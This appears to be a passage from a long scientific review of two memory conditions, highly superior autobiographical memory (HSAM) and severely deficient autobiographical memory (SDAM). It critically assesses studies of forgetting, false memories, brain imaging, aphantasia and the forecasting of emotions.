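LePort and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM are comparable to controls on most laboratory tests. Five of the eight comparisons support this conclusion, but the HSAM group averaged higher on all eight. Only seven to eleven people took each test, so the study could easily have missed modest advantages. The yes-or-no questions were also too easy to reveal one, since controls averaged more than 13 out of 15. On the general index of the Wechsler Memory Scale, a standard clinical battery, AJ scored near the maximum, while two other people with HSAM scored in the average range. Any general advantage is small compared with the gap on the random dates, where the HSAM group scored ten times as high as the controls.

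A later experiment by LePort's group, described in a review by Talbot and colleagues, shows that the advantage is narrower still. The experimenter chatted with each participant, asking how the weekend had been, for example, and told stories of her own, including one about seeing a gun on campus. A week and a month later, people with HSAM recalled what they themselves had said better than controls did, but they recalled the experimenter's stories no better. If they simply recorded whatever happened to them, they should have remembered both sides of the conversation.

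### Forgetting over ten years

LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, measured how quickly people with HSAM lose the details of ordinary days. They interviewed participants by telephone about each day of the past week and about the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier, allowing two minutes per date. A month later they called without warning and asked about the original week again. In the main analysis, they compared 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls on internal details, which are those specific to the day.

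At one week, the two groups recalled about the same amount. People with HSAM gave roughly 18 more details about each day than controls at one month, 17 more at one year and 14 more at ten years (these are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals). People with HSAM also forgot, losing about 15 details from each day between the first call and the second, while controls lost about twice as many. By the second call, only half the controls remembered enough of the week for the researchers to analyse what kind of details had survived.

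LePort and colleagues infer that people with HSAM take in their days normally but retain them better. Better retention is well supported, but the finding of no significant difference at one week is less secure. Almost everyone had more to say about recent days than fitted into two minutes, so the time limit may have hidden a difference. The researchers retested five people from each group without a limit and again found no significant difference, but groups that small could miss a real one. Under the time limit, people with HSAM also kept more peripheral details as the week went on, meaning details that could be removed without changing the story, such as the time of a dentist's appointment.

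### False memories and a readiness to say yes

In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tried three standard ways of producing false memories on twenty people with HSAM. In one, participants study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember the word "sleep", which was not on it. People with HSAM made this mistake as often as controls. According to Talbot and colleagues, people with HSAM were also as likely as controls to claim to remember news footage that does not exist, and they had slightly more false memories after receiving misleading information.

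These results are compatible with the near-perfect accuracy of the 2012 participants, because nobody had tried to mislead them. Remembering word lists is very different from remembering one's own life, though the question about footage is more similar, since it concerns what someone remembers watching. People with HSAM apparently reconstruct the past from stored pieces, as Conway's model holds that everyone does, and a suggestion can be mixed in with those pieces.

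Frithsen and colleagues found another source of error when they gave recognition tests to fifteen people with HSAM. Participants in these tests see a series of items and say which ones they have seen before. People who say yes more readily recognise more of the old items but also accept more new ones. The HSAM group said yes more readily than controls did. A similar readiness could raise scores on the random-dates quiz, where volunteers earn a point for a personal event that nobody checks, but it could not explain getting 97% of the weekdays right.

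### Whether HSAM is a failure to forget

People with HSAM do forget, as the 2016 study showed, despite press claims that they never do. They might still lack some ordinary means of discarding what they don't need. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* (2025) reports a test of this idea in 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls. Participants lay in a scanner and saw words one at a time. Four seconds after each word appeared, they saw a letter that was the cue to either remember or forget it. Five minutes after the last word, they took a recognition test.

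Participants recognised 75% of the words they had tried to remember and 64% of those they had tried to forget. The drop was about the same in both groups, at 10 percentage points in people with HSAM and 12 in those without. A Bayesian analysis can provide evidence that two groups do not differ, and here it gave moderate evidence, about four to one, that they forgot equally.

People with HSAM did, however, show more activity in several frontal and parietal regions while the word was on the screen, before they knew whether to remember or forget it. When they succeeded in forgetting a word, they had more activity in regions along the midline of the brain. The researchers propose that people with HSAM process everything more fully from the start and then have to work harder to forget it, but they acknowledge that the early activity could equally reflect a word calling up memories. The experiment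 also tested only single words over a few minutes, and someone who can forget a word on request may still be unable to forget a bad experience from years ago.

Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, started from nearly the opposite idea, that a person with so many memories might need unusually strong inhibition, the ability to suppress irrelevant thoughts and impulses, to avoid being overwhelmed by them. They tested DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist who had scored over 90% on both screening quizzes and who says he can control his recall. DT and 20 men of similar age and education did six tasks, including naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour and completing sentences with words that made no sense.

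DT was not reliably better or worse than the controls at any of these tasks. But comparing one person with twenty could have detected only a very large difference, and on several tasks the controls were close to perfect. Only one task involved memory. Participants heard lists of 24 words and tried to recall them. In two of the three rounds, they could see some of the words during recall. In the third round, with two-thirds of the list supplied, DT scored 75% and the controls averaged 49%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the result most worth repeating with more people.

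Since inhibition did not seem to explain DT's control, Talbot and colleagues suggested cue overload. On this account, a sight or sound linked to many memories is less likely to trigger any one of them. A person with HSAM has so many memories for each cue that few should come to mind involuntarily.

The next case does not fit that prediction. Cleary, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, describe a woman whose scores on standard memory tests were unremarkable. On a questionnaire about how often memories arise without an attempt to recall them, she scored two standard deviations above the average from earlier research, which would put her in roughly the top 3% if scores follow a normal curve. Cleary and colleagues propose that these intrusions help her retain her memories. The reverse could also be true, since a person who remembers more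 of her past has more memories that can intrude. Her report resembles Jill Price's account of memories that come unasked, but DT's does not, so people with the same ability apparently differ greatly in how much control they have over it.

### Rehearsal, dates and retrieval

If frequent intrusions do strengthen memory, they are a form of rehearsal, which is the explanation LePort and colleagues favour. People remember things better after retrieving them several times, and some people with HSAM say they go over past days to send themselves to sleep. Among 19 participants in the 2016 study, those with more obsessional symptoms repeated more of the same details a month later, and symptom scores accounted for 30% of the variation in how many they repeated. The researchers think the strengthening is incidental. Remembering a whole life through deliberate practice would take the dedication that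 memory champions give to memorising packs of cards.

Rehearsal would explain why people remember their own side of a conversation and forget the experimenter's, because most people replay their own lives more than a stranger's anecdotes. The correlation does not establish which came first, since someone who can recall any day of 1998 also has more to ruminate about. DT also scored well below the cut-off for obsessive-compulsive disorder, so any rehearsal he did would need another cause.

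Dates may help in a different way. An office worker has hundreds of memories of eating lunch at her desk, and they blur together. A date gives each lunch its own label, which she could use to find it again. All eleven participants in the 2012 study knew the calendar thoroughly, including that it repeats every 28 years, although they hardly ever studied it. Most said the weekday for a date simply came to them. All but one had difficulty with dates outside their own lifetimes, which suggests that they were mostly remembering weekdays rather than calculating them. Several turned the strings of digits in the laboratory test into dates.

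This explanation also points to a weakness in the studies of retention. Researchers ask about the past by date, which suits people who organise their lives that way. A control who recalls nothing when asked about 12 April 2004 might remember the day well if someone mentioned a power cut that day. RS, a woman with HSAM, provides some support for this concern, because she did no better than controls when she freely described events from different periods of her life.

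Other evidence suggests that dates are only part of the explanation. In the 2012 study, researchers asked about events such as eighteenth birthdays by name rather than by date, and the eleven participants with HSAM gave nearly six times as many details as controls. The scanner study by Santangelo and colleagues cued memories with phrases such as the first or last time the person had done something. The eight people with HSAM still found their memories faster than controls and described them in more detail.

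Faster access raises the possibility that people with HSAM store about as much as everyone else but retrieve it better. The student BB took less than two seconds on average to find a memory after seeing a date. Researchers had tested him on the same dates three months earlier, and he now found a memory for 43 of the 50 dates he had remembered then and for 15 of the 50 he had not. He may have had those 15 memories all along and failed to retrieve them the first time, though he could also have worked some of them out in the meantime. The 2026 study by Pedale and colleagues found no reliable difference in speed between people with HSAM, who took about 5.1 seconds to find a memory, and controls, who took about 5.6. However, the controls found no memory on about one trial in ten, while the people with HSAM always found one.

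The three explanations are compatible. Recalling a day also rehearses it, and knowing the date makes the day easier to recall. A child slightly inclined towards any of these habits might strengthen the others for years before a researcher met her. The eleven participants in 2012 said that they had noticed their memory for events at about ten and a half and their unusual knowledge of dates about a year later. If they are right, their knowledge of dates may have resulted from their memory for events, but they were recalling this decades later.

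### A thirteen-year-old

Studying someone younger reduces this problem. Pedale, Puccio and colleagues (2026), in *Highly superior autobiographical memory in early adolescence*, describe AA, a 13-year-old Italian boy whose mother had noticed that he could name the weekday for dates years in the past and say what he had done. The adult quizzes were no use for someone so young, so the researchers made a new test for each child. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists had never seen this extremely rare memory condition in a child*, parents supplied a list of their child's interests, such as sports championships and films, along with screenshots of the school's digital register from the past five or six months and photographs of family trips from the past four or five years. The children had to identify and date the events.

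AA scored 96.3%, while his 11-year-old sister and six children of about his age averaged 19.6%. He made no mistakes about public events or school, and got 90% on questions about family trips, against 35.2% for the others. His sister is a useful comparison, since she presumably went on many of the same trips. His scores on standard tests of memory and thinking were ordinary.

AA also scored above the clinical threshold for obsessional tendencies on a children's questionnaire, especially for doubting and checking. He could therefore already have been rehearsing his memories by the age of 13, so his case cannot separate rehearsal from the other explanations. The test also cannot rule out that he had spent more time than the other children looking at the family photographs. His memories evidently contained more than dates, though, because two years later he described two events from his life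 with an average of 49 internal details each, when most adolescents give fewer than 35.

Pedale and colleagues argue that AA's case challenges the usual view that autobiographical memory matures at around 15 to 17. One boy's case can show that an exceptional memory is possible before that age, but it is weaker evidence about how memory develops in other children.

### Brain findings

Brain scans have not settled the role of rehearsal. In 2012 LePort and colleagues compared their eleven participants with 19 controls and reported differences in nine regions, including the uncinate fascicle, a bundle of fibres that connects the temporal and frontal lobes, and the area around the caudate and putamen, deep structures important for habits. In their 2016 paper, they described the caudate and putamen as enlarged, as in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and took this as support for rehearsal.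 But the 2012 scans had shown a higher concentration of grey matter in that area on the right side and, in an analysis of shape, a contraction on the left.

Results from single cases also conflict. BB had more grey matter than controls in parts of the left hemisphere, including the putamen. A man known as HK had a smaller caudate, putamen and hippocampus on both sides and a larger right amygdala, but he is blind, which could affect the comparison. Several other studies, including the one of RS, found no significant structural differences.

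Findings on how brain regions work together are also inconsistent. In one man, the left hippocampus had stronger links with parts of the frontal lobe than in controls, whereas a group of eight had weaker links between the hippocampus and other frontal regions. The same eight people had more activity than controls in frontal and parietal regions while searching for a memory. This could reflect easier retrieval, but it could also reflect a lifetime of practice at retrieving memories.

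In 2026, Pedale and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical rhythms through the scalp, to study three men with HSAM and 16 controls. Participants heard cues such as "the first time you drove a car" and searched for a memory. During the search, the researchers measured theta rhythms over the front of the head, which other researchers have linked to mental control. Theta power rose by 129% for older memories and 64% for newer ones in the men with HSAM, and by 66% and 74% in controls. As participants then relived the memory, alpha power at the back of the head rose and then fell in controls but stayed fairly steady in the men with HSAM. Pedale and colleagues suggest that these patterns reflect efficient searching and perhaps more vivid images.

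One of the three men could easily have produced such a pattern on his own. The statistical model also treats many readings from the same person as separate evidence about the difference between older and newer memories, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The older memories were not quite comparable either, since they went back 24 years on average in the men with HSAM and 16 in the controls. *Reduced Theta and Alpha power during autobiographical memory retrieval*, a conference abstract by Pedale, Daviddi and colleagues, reported lower theta and alpha power in one person with HSAM. For now, we cannot tell from the scans and recordings whether a given person has HSAM or how she came to have it.

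### What "near-total" can mean

The best-tested individuals miss some days. Talbot and colleagues note that BB gave detailed memories for 88.4% of 500 dates. GC, the oldest person in the literature, recalled a memory for 15 of 18 dates in the scanner and still passed the screening quizzes at 80. Both recall scores are far above the 8.5% that controls managed.

The scores also count days, and a day counts as remembered if the person can recall one event from it. A woman who knows that she had lunch with her sister on a particular Tuesday in 1994 gets credit for that day even if she has forgotten the other fifteen waking hours. Like everyone else, she has forgotten most of what happened on the days she remembers. "Near-total" is accurate if it means that she can recall some dated event from most days since her teens, and that she is usually right when there is a record to check.

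## Tests of people who cannot relive their past

Researchers can check whether someone with HSAM names the right weekday for a date. It is harder to test a woman's claim that she never relives anything, because she may describe her wedding accurately and at length from what she knows about it. Researchers studying SDAM have therefore looked for signs of reliving that depend less on how well a person tells a story.

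### The first three cases

Palombo and colleagues studied a married woman of 52, a single man of 40 and a man of 49 who lived with his partner. Two were American and one was British, according to the University of Toronto's *Living in the third person*. All three had jobs. They said they had never been able to relive events, though they became fully aware of this only in their late teens or early adulthood. Two had been depressed many years earlier, with no sign that it had lasted, according to Jarrett's *Some perfectly healthy people can’t remember their own lives* (2015).

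On standard tests of intelligence and memory, the three mostly scored at or above the normal level. The main exception was a test in which people copy a complicated line drawing and later redraw it from memory, which all three did badly at the redrawing stage. Conti and colleagues point out that one of them also had trouble copying the drawing, so that person's difficulty may have been partly with seeing or planning it.

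In the Autobiographical Interview, the researchers asked about common kinds of life event and about incidents the participants had chosen after checking their calendars or asking people close to them. The three gave significantly fewer event details about their teens and youth than 15 matched controls did. Their results for recent events were closer to normal, but they described their memories from every period as almost entirely lacking a first-person perspective or any sense of reliving.

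The researchers suspected that the recent scores were too high, because scorers had counted a detail as belonging to the event when in doubt, and participants had learned to compensate for their poor memories by studying diaries and photographs. The method of choosing events may also have raised the scores, because someone who has just read "Anna's birthday, Luigi's, taxi home in the rain" in her calendar can give an occasion, a place and the weather without remembering the evening.

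Palombo and colleagues also had the three try to recall personal events in a brain scanner. The three had less activity than controls in parts of the temporal lobes and in two regions near the midline, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. All of these areas are usually active when people remember their lives.

In a separate test, Palombo and colleagues measured the brain's electrical responses as participants tried to recognise faces. A person can recognise a face because she recollects the occasion on which she saw it, or because it feels familiar even though she cannot recall where she saw it. Recollection usually produces a distinct electrical response, which the researchers could not find in the three participants.

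This helps to explain the normal scores on standard tests. In many of those tests, people have to say whether a word was on a list or what happened in a story, which they can often do from familiarity or knowledge of the content. Palombo and colleagues found that learning and memory were intact on tasks that could be done this way.

The recordings make the participants' accounts more credible but provide little evidence about the cause, because a person who recalls less, for whatever reason, will probably have less activity in the regions that support recall. With only three participants, a weak signature could also easily go undetected.

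The scans made developmental amnesia an unlikely explanation. In that condition, damage early in life destroys much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events. The three participants had no brain damage, and their right hippocampus was only slightly smaller than that of controls.

### DR's scores

DR, the Italian woman whom Conti and colleagues described in 2023, first came to their laboratory of her own accord in 2017. She has satisfying relationships and an active life, but gets frustrated when, for example, a friend is astonished that she doesn't remember a trip they took together. She said she had always been slow to learn, though she could pick up sequences of movements, as in dancing. To find an event from a period of her life, she uses facts about herself to "jump" from one event to another until she reaches it.

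The table gives some of her results. Italian norms sort many test scores into five bands, from 0 (abnormal) to 4 (about average or better).

| Test | DR's score | Compared with norms |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a list of 15 words after a delay | 11 | Band 4 |
| Retelling a short story | 20 | Band 4 |
| Copying a complex figure | 35 out of 36 | Band 3 |
| Redrawing the figure after a delay | 15.5 out of 36 | Band 2 |
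| Public events, 1994–1997 | 3 | Below the cut-off of 3.6 |
| Public events, 1990–1993 | 4 | Just above the cut-off of 3.9 |
| Public events, 1986–1989 | 2 | Below the cut-off of 3.5 |
| Picking out famous names | | Band 3 |
| Knowing who the famous people were | 4.77 | Band 0 |

She learned words and stories well, although she felt slow. She also scored in the normal range when redrawing the figure, so SDAM apparently does not require the poor visual memory found in the first three cases.

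Her low scores on public events and famous people are more surprising, because people with SDAM are supposed to remember facts. Conti and colleagues note that people with HSAM do unusually well on public events, so people with SDAM might be expected to do badly. But the norms for the events questionnaire date from 2002 or earlier, when its latest events were only a few years old, and those events were twenty years old when DR took it. That would not explain her poor knowledge of famous people, which a different test measured. Conti and colleagues call hers the first report of such a deficit in SDAM, and it may be peculiar to her.

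In the Autobiographical Interview, Conti and colleagues compared DR's ratio of internal to total details with those of seven women of similar age and education. They used a version of the t-test for single cases:

t = (x − m) ÷ (s × √((n + 1) ÷ n))

Here x is DR's ratio, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The square root allows for the uncertainty from having so few controls. DR's t was −2.04, which puts her about 2.2 standard deviations below the average control. The published p-value of .04 is for a one-sided test, which looks only for a deficit. That is reasonable, since the researchers expected a deficit, but a two-sided test would give about .09.

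DR's ratio was low for childhood (about 3.3 standard deviations below the controls) and adolescence (about 2.2). It did not differ significantly from the controls' for the years after 18. The first three cases had much the same pattern.

DR also gave more semantic details than the controls, by more than six standard deviations, but did not differ from them on the other kinds of external detail. These extra facts could account for much of her low ratio. In the invented story about Porto, adding nine facts would have cut the ratio from 0.60 to 0.38 with no loss of memory. The extra facts also fit DR's own description of her memories as abstracted, and she may be using facts to fill in for what she cannot relive.

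### Putting a life in order

Conti and colleagues then examined whether DR knew the order of events in her life. For each of five periods, she had 90 seconds to list specific events and another 90 seconds to list people she had met. In the scanner, she saw these items one after another and judged whether each came earlier or later in her life than the previous one. The researchers compared her with nineteen younger women who had done the same task for an earlier study, taking their age into account.

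DR ordered the people as accurately as the controls did and the events slightly less accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant. She could therefore name particular events and place them in sequence. This doesn't require reliving the events, because someone can put leaving school and getting married in order just by knowing which came first.

In all the women, part of the visual cortex was more active for events than for people, but the difference was much larger in DR. Conti and colleagues suggest that ordering events took her more effort and that she was compensating. They present this cautiously, with good reason, because they compared one woman with younger controls.

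### A tour of a hospital

All these studies are limited because nobody knows exactly what happened at the events people describe. Levine's laboratory therefore staged an event. In *Exit light, enter night*, a conference abstract, Simpson, Baena Pérez and colleagues (2024) describe taking nine people with SDAM and nine controls on an audio tour of artworks and installations arranged like a museum at Baycrest Hospital in Toronto. Participants then judged whether statements about the items' order or appearance were true or false. They took different versions of the test immediately after the tour, 12 hours later following a night's sleep, after a week and after a month.

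On the first two tests, people with SDAM did as well as controls or better. After a week, their memory had declined steeply, especially for the order of the items. The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity overnight to check whether sleep failed to strengthen new memories in SDAM, but found no significant differences in sleep between the groups. They conclude that people with SDAM take in events normally and then forget them unusually fast.

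Nine people per group is a small sample, but the participants could not have prepared from diaries or family stories, and the researchers knew the right answers. The result makes it unlikely that people with SDAM simply fail to notice what happens to them.

Simpson and colleagues say the decline mirrors the interview findings, where the deficits were clearest for remote periods, but the timescales are very different. If people with SDAM lose the details of an event within weeks, their memories from ten months ago should be as sparse as their memories from age twelve. But DR's ratios were unremarkable for every period after 18, including events that could have been decades old.

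Compensation fits the interview results better. The first three cases fully realised that their memories were unusual at around the age when the interview scores begin to improve, and Conti and colleagues speculate that DR also developed her strategies in early adulthood. A person who knows she will forget may start going over events, keeping a calendar and asking friends what happened, which she could not have done at eight. The tour may therefore measure how fast memories fade, while the interviews measure how well people have learned to cope with that.

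### Brain structure

The findings on brain structure conflict. Conti and colleagues found that DR's cortex was thinner than that of five controls in four areas, including the left retrosplenial complex and part of the right angular gyrus. Both belong to networks that support autobiographical memory. But the p-values were between .025 and .043, and the atlas they used divides the cortex into 360 areas. Comparing about eighty of them would be enough to produce four such results by chance.

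Peng and Levine, also in a conference abstract, compared the thickness and volume of 68 brain regions in a larger group with SDAM and matched controls. Both measures were similar overall, with hints that the SDAM group had slightly more tissue in orbitofrontal and medial temporal regions linked to semantic memory. The two studies could both be right, since they measured different regions in different people, but the group result does not support the idea that SDAM comes from a thin cortex.

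The relative size of the left and right hippocampus may be more informative. In most people, the right is larger. Peng and Levine report that in people with SDAM, the two are about equal or the left is larger, which is consistent with the slightly small right hippocampus in the first three cases. They take this as a sign that people with SDAM rely more on words and facts. The size difference could be a cause of SDAM or a result of decades of remembering that way.

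### Starting from a complaint

DR, like Susie McKinnon before her, approached the researchers herself. SDAM has no formal diagnostic criteria, according to Aphantasia Network's *Connection Between Aphantasia and SDAM*, a summary of an interview with Levine, so identifying it depends heavily on a person's own complaint.

A woman who is convinced that she can't remember her childhood may stop searching after a few seconds, which could bias the results. She would then give fewer details and have less activity in the brain's memory regions, even if the memories were there. DR did not take the tests that psychologists use to detect exaggeration or poor effort. But she had no lawsuit or disability claim that would reward a low score, and she did well at learning words and stories.

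The tour results are the best answer to this worry. Someone who gives up easily should do badly straight away, but the participants with SDAM did at least as well as controls for the first 12 hours. Low confidence might still have hurt them more as time passed, though answering a true-or-false question takes less searching of memory than describing a day in 1985 to an interviewer.

It is harder to know whether people with the label all have the same condition. The first three cases remembered the drawing badly but had normal memory for facts, while DR had nearly the reverse. The military veteran whom Salim and colleagues diagnosed in 2026 gave mostly factual details in an autobiographical interview, and his recollections had little vividness or emotion, particularly for remote events. The diagnosis also relied on ruling out alternatives. He had no intrusive memories or avoidance that would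 suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. Dissociative amnesia, in which people lose access to their past without significant brain damage, often after severe stress, seemed unlikely because his difficulty covered his entire life. This reasoning is clinically sensible, but it could group together people whose memories are poor for different reasons.

### How much is missing imagery?

Aphantasia is the absence, or near absence, of voluntary mental imagery. According to Aphantasia Network, most people with aphantasia report poor autobiographical memory, and the reverse is also true. Perhaps SDAM is just an effect of aphantasia, and people with it cannot relive past events because they cannot picture them.

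There is good evidence that people with aphantasia remember their lives in less detail. McCormick and Lange (2025), in *Missing images*, review several studies that compared them with controls. People with aphantasia gave fewer details about both recent and remote events, and were less confident in their memories. They said less about time, place and emotion as well as giving fewer visual details.

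McCormick and Lange argue that this happens because a remembered event needs a scene, such as a room or a street, and its other details depend on that scene. Losing one kind of visual ability is much less harmful. People who can't recognise faces, for example, do not have dramatic gaps in their autobiographical memory.

Some brain findings in the two conditions are also similar. In one study that McCormick and Lange describe, people with aphantasia had less activity than controls in the hippocampus and more in visual areas while recalling their lives. DR's visual cortex was unusually active too. Stronger connections between the hippocampus and visual cortex went with better visualising in controls but worse visualising in people with aphantasia. Peng and Levine cite work that found weaker communication between these regions in SDAM. The extra visual activity may be compensating, unsuccessfully,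 for the lack of something that the hippocampus normally uses to build a scene.

This evidence does not yet show that missing imagery causes SDAM. In 2023, Conti and colleagues knew of no study that had formally tested the imagery of anyone with SDAM. Imagery can be tested without relying on self-report, because most people's pupils narrow when they imagine something bright, and the pupils of people with aphantasia narrow less. Giving this test to people with SDAM would at least show how many of them have aphantasia. If even a few had normal imagery but still could not relive their past, a lack of imagery could not fully explain SDAM.

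Interviews also show a difference between aphantasia and SDAM. In a study that Conti and colleagues cite, people with aphantasia gave fewer event details for both recent and remote periods, whereas in SDAM the deficit is mainly in remote ones. This might mean that the conditions are distinct, or only that the people with SDAM had worked harder at keeping track of their recent lives.

People blind from birth offer another way to test how much reliving depends on visual images. McCormick and Lange propose that these people build scenes from sound and touch that can support vivid reliving, though they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Conti and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a study in which blind participants retrieved autobiographical memories less proficiently than sighted ones, despite reporting more auditory imagery. If McCormick and Lange are right, a person who lacked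 only visual images could still relive a concert by its sound, and only a wider deficit would prevent all reliving.

Imagery and reliving might also both be impaired because they depend on the ability to construct scenes. The first three cases had trouble imagining future events as well as recalling past ones, which fits a common cause. If so, aphantasia would often occur with SDAM but not cause it.

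### One end of a range, or a separate condition?

Salim and colleagues argue that the veteran's case supports the view that autobiographical memory lies on a spectrum, which Palombo and colleagues also held in their 2018 review. A single case is weak evidence for this view, because one very low score could occur whether or not the view is correct.

The best evidence for a continuum is that few measurements of people with SDAM fall far outside the ordinary range. The group differences in brain structure are subtle. If ratios on the Autobiographical Interview follow a normal curve, between one and two women in a hundred would score as low as DR. The experiments on forgetting also suggest a symmetry with HSAM. People with HSAM recalled about as much as controls from the previous week and then retained more of it, whereas people with SDAM remembered the tour normally for a day and then retained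 less. Perhaps people vary mostly in how quickly they forget the details of their lives, with HSAM at the slow end and SDAM at the fast end. But the studies used very different tests, so this is a hypothesis at best.

The main evidence that SDAM is a separate condition is that people with it report no reliving at all, while one might expect people who are merely bad at reliving to report it as faint or occasional. Palombo and colleagues also describe the brain signs of recollection as absent, though Jarrett describes the scans as showing reduced activity. It is difficult to tell a very weak signal from none in three people, and their own reports can't resolve the question because they have only their own memories to judge by.

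Height poses a similar problem. A doctor cannot tell from height alone whether a man is at the short end of normal variation or has a growth disorder. She would have to find a cause that ordinary short men lack. SDAM researchers could look for such a cause, or they could test thousands of people who had not complained about their memories and see whether the lowest scorers form a distinct cluster. So far they have mostly compared people who report an extreme deficit with ordinary controls, which leaves out everyone in between. A continuum seems more likely on present evidence, but these studies were unlikely to reveal a gap even if one exists.

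### What people with SDAM are missing

A person might be unable to relive an event because she never stored a memory of it, because she stored one but can't retrieve it, or because she recalls the facts without re-experiencing the event.

The tour results rule out a general failure to store events. Twelve hours later, people with SDAM could still judge what the artworks looked like and in what order they had seen them. DR could also list events from her life and put them in order, though she may have learned about some of them from other people.

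Retrieval failure is harder to rule out. If the memories were intact but inaccessible, good reminders should help, yet DR said that reminders from people close to her did not. A true-or-false question is a strong reminder because it supplies the detail, and the person only has to judge whether it is right. People with SDAM did much worse on such questions after a week, which suggests that the details were lost. This isn't conclusive, because a particular cue can fail to retrieve a memory that still exists.

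The evidence best fits the idea that people with severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) retrieve their past as fact. The first three participants could give details of recent events but described almost no sense of reliving them, and they recognised things without the electrical brain activity associated with recollection. Tarder-Stoll, Sekeres and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Episodic Memory* that people hold several representations of the same event at once, from a vivid and detailed one to a bare outline, and that the experiential detail depends on the hippocampus. People with SDAM may have the outline without the vivid version, as most people probably do for much of their distant past.

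People with SDAM also seem to forget faster. For a day after an event they may know as much about it as anyone else, but a few weeks later they may know only that it happened and a handful of facts. Researchers don't yet know whether this faster forgetting causes, or is caused by, their inability to relive events, which affects even recent memories. Aphantasia Network suggests that memories fade faster without images to reinforce them. Too little replaying would then explain the forgetting, just as the rehearsal theory explains HSAM by excessive replaying.

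People with SDAM keep knowledge from their own experience without reliving it. The participants who remembered the order of the artworks knew it because they had been on the tour. Philosophers who use SDAM as an example should therefore be careful not to treat it as a case of people learning their whole past at second hand, as one might learn about a grandparent's. Brons uses this separation between knowledge and reliving to question whether episodic memory is a single faculty.

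Nobody has yet measured both what people know about an event and whether they relive it, in the same people for the same event. Simpson and colleagues tested what participants knew about the tour, while Palombo and colleagues interviewed participants about reliving events that the researchers could not verify. A researcher could settle much of the matter by asking people with SDAM whether they relive any of a tour the morning after it, when they can still describe it correctly.

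## Deciding, planning and predicting feelings

Suppose two women are deciding whether to go camping for a week. One remembers lying awake on wet ground in 2019, feels some of the misery again and books a hotel. The other has SDAM and can't relive her past. She knows only that she once went camping and didn't like it, but she may well book the hotel too. Susan Bluck's directive function, the idea that memories of one's life help to guide behaviour, suggests that the first woman has an advantage, but it isn't obvious what it is.

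### From remembering to choosing

One answer is that the first woman can try out the holiday in her head. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed in 2007 that people imagine the future by taking details from episodic memories and recombining them into events that haven't happened. Someone who has never camped in Norway can put together a tent from one memory and a cold lake from another, and then notice how the scene makes her feel. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted and remembered emotion*, point out that people rely on such predicted feelings for decisions as large as changing careers and as small as what to cook, and work harder for outcomes they expect to feel strongly about. (The first author is Linda Levine, not the Brian Levine whose laboratory named SDAM.)

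Some of the early evidence came from people with episodic amnesia. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) describes K.C., who could not recall a single event from his life after a motorcycle accident. He still knew facts about himself and the world, but when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future, he reported a mental "blankness". His case led Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past episodes in order to imagine future ones. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, when another well-known patient, H.M., was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

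If choices depend on this kind of imagining, people with SDAM should imagine the future in less detail and misjudge how events will make them feel. They might also take small rewards now over larger ones later, because the later ones would not appeal to them much. People with HSAM have more details to recombine, so they should imagine the future more fully and predict their feelings better. The prediction for HSAM is weaker, since ordinary memory may already supply enough detail.

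Irish and Piguet (2013), in *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*, give a reason to doubt the prediction for SDAM as well. They argue that semantic memory supplies the framework and meaning for any event a person imagines. A man preparing for his first job interview has no past interviews to recombine, but he knows that someone will probably ask why he wants the job. If planning depends mostly on this kind of knowledge, people with SDAM could plan about as well as anyone else.

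### Imagined futures in HSAM

Gibson and colleagues tested how RS, the woman with HSAM who also has autism and several psychiatric diagnoses, imagines the future. As Talbot and colleagues recount, RS heard or saw single words and used each one to imagine an event in her own future. She described these events in more detail than controls did. She then described two scenes unrelated to her life: a scene from Cinderella and the "Cookie Theft", a drawing of a chaotic kitchen that clinicians use to test language. She described these scenes in no more detail than controls did, and she repeated herself more often than they did.

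The second result makes it unlikely that RS simply talks more than other people. Her advantage seems to apply only to her own life, as one would expect if she was drawing on her memories. But then it is puzzling that her free descriptions of past events were no better than those of controls. Perhaps the words helped her find memories that did not come to mind when she was asked broadly for something from her adolescence.

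A detailed picture of the future may also be wrong, and having one doesn't ensure that a person will remember to act on it. RS and MM, a man with HSAM, both had ordinary prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home.

### Forecasting feelings about an election

Levine and colleagues tested whether people with HSAM are better at predicting their emotions. Levine, Lench and colleagues had argued in an earlier review, *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, that predicting and remembering emotion both rely on episodic memory. They therefore expected people with exceptional memories to do better at both.

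Three weeks before the 2016 American presidential election, participants rated from 1 to 9 how happy, angry and scared they would feel if Donald Trump won. About two days after he won, they rated how they felt. Three weeks after the election, they tried to remember those feelings. The researchers subtracted the average of anger and fear from happiness to get a score between −8 and 8. A woman who rated her happiness 2, her anger 7 and her fear 5 would score −4. If she had predicted −6, her error would be two points.

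The table compares the 33 people with HSAM to the 957 others, a mix of students and people who signed up through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

| Measure | HSAM | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual feelings | .86 | .86 |
| Correlation between remembered and actual feelings | .95 | .93 |
| Average error when predicting | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| Average error when remembering | 1.09 | 1.31 |
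| Confidence in the prediction, from 1 to 9 | 6.63 | 6.96 |
| Confidence in the memory, from 1 to 9 | 6.61 | 6.41 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. People with HSAM rated their memories as more detailed than the others did, but they were not clearly more accurate. This fits the results for the larger group, in which people with vivid predictions were much more confident in them but hardly more accurate.

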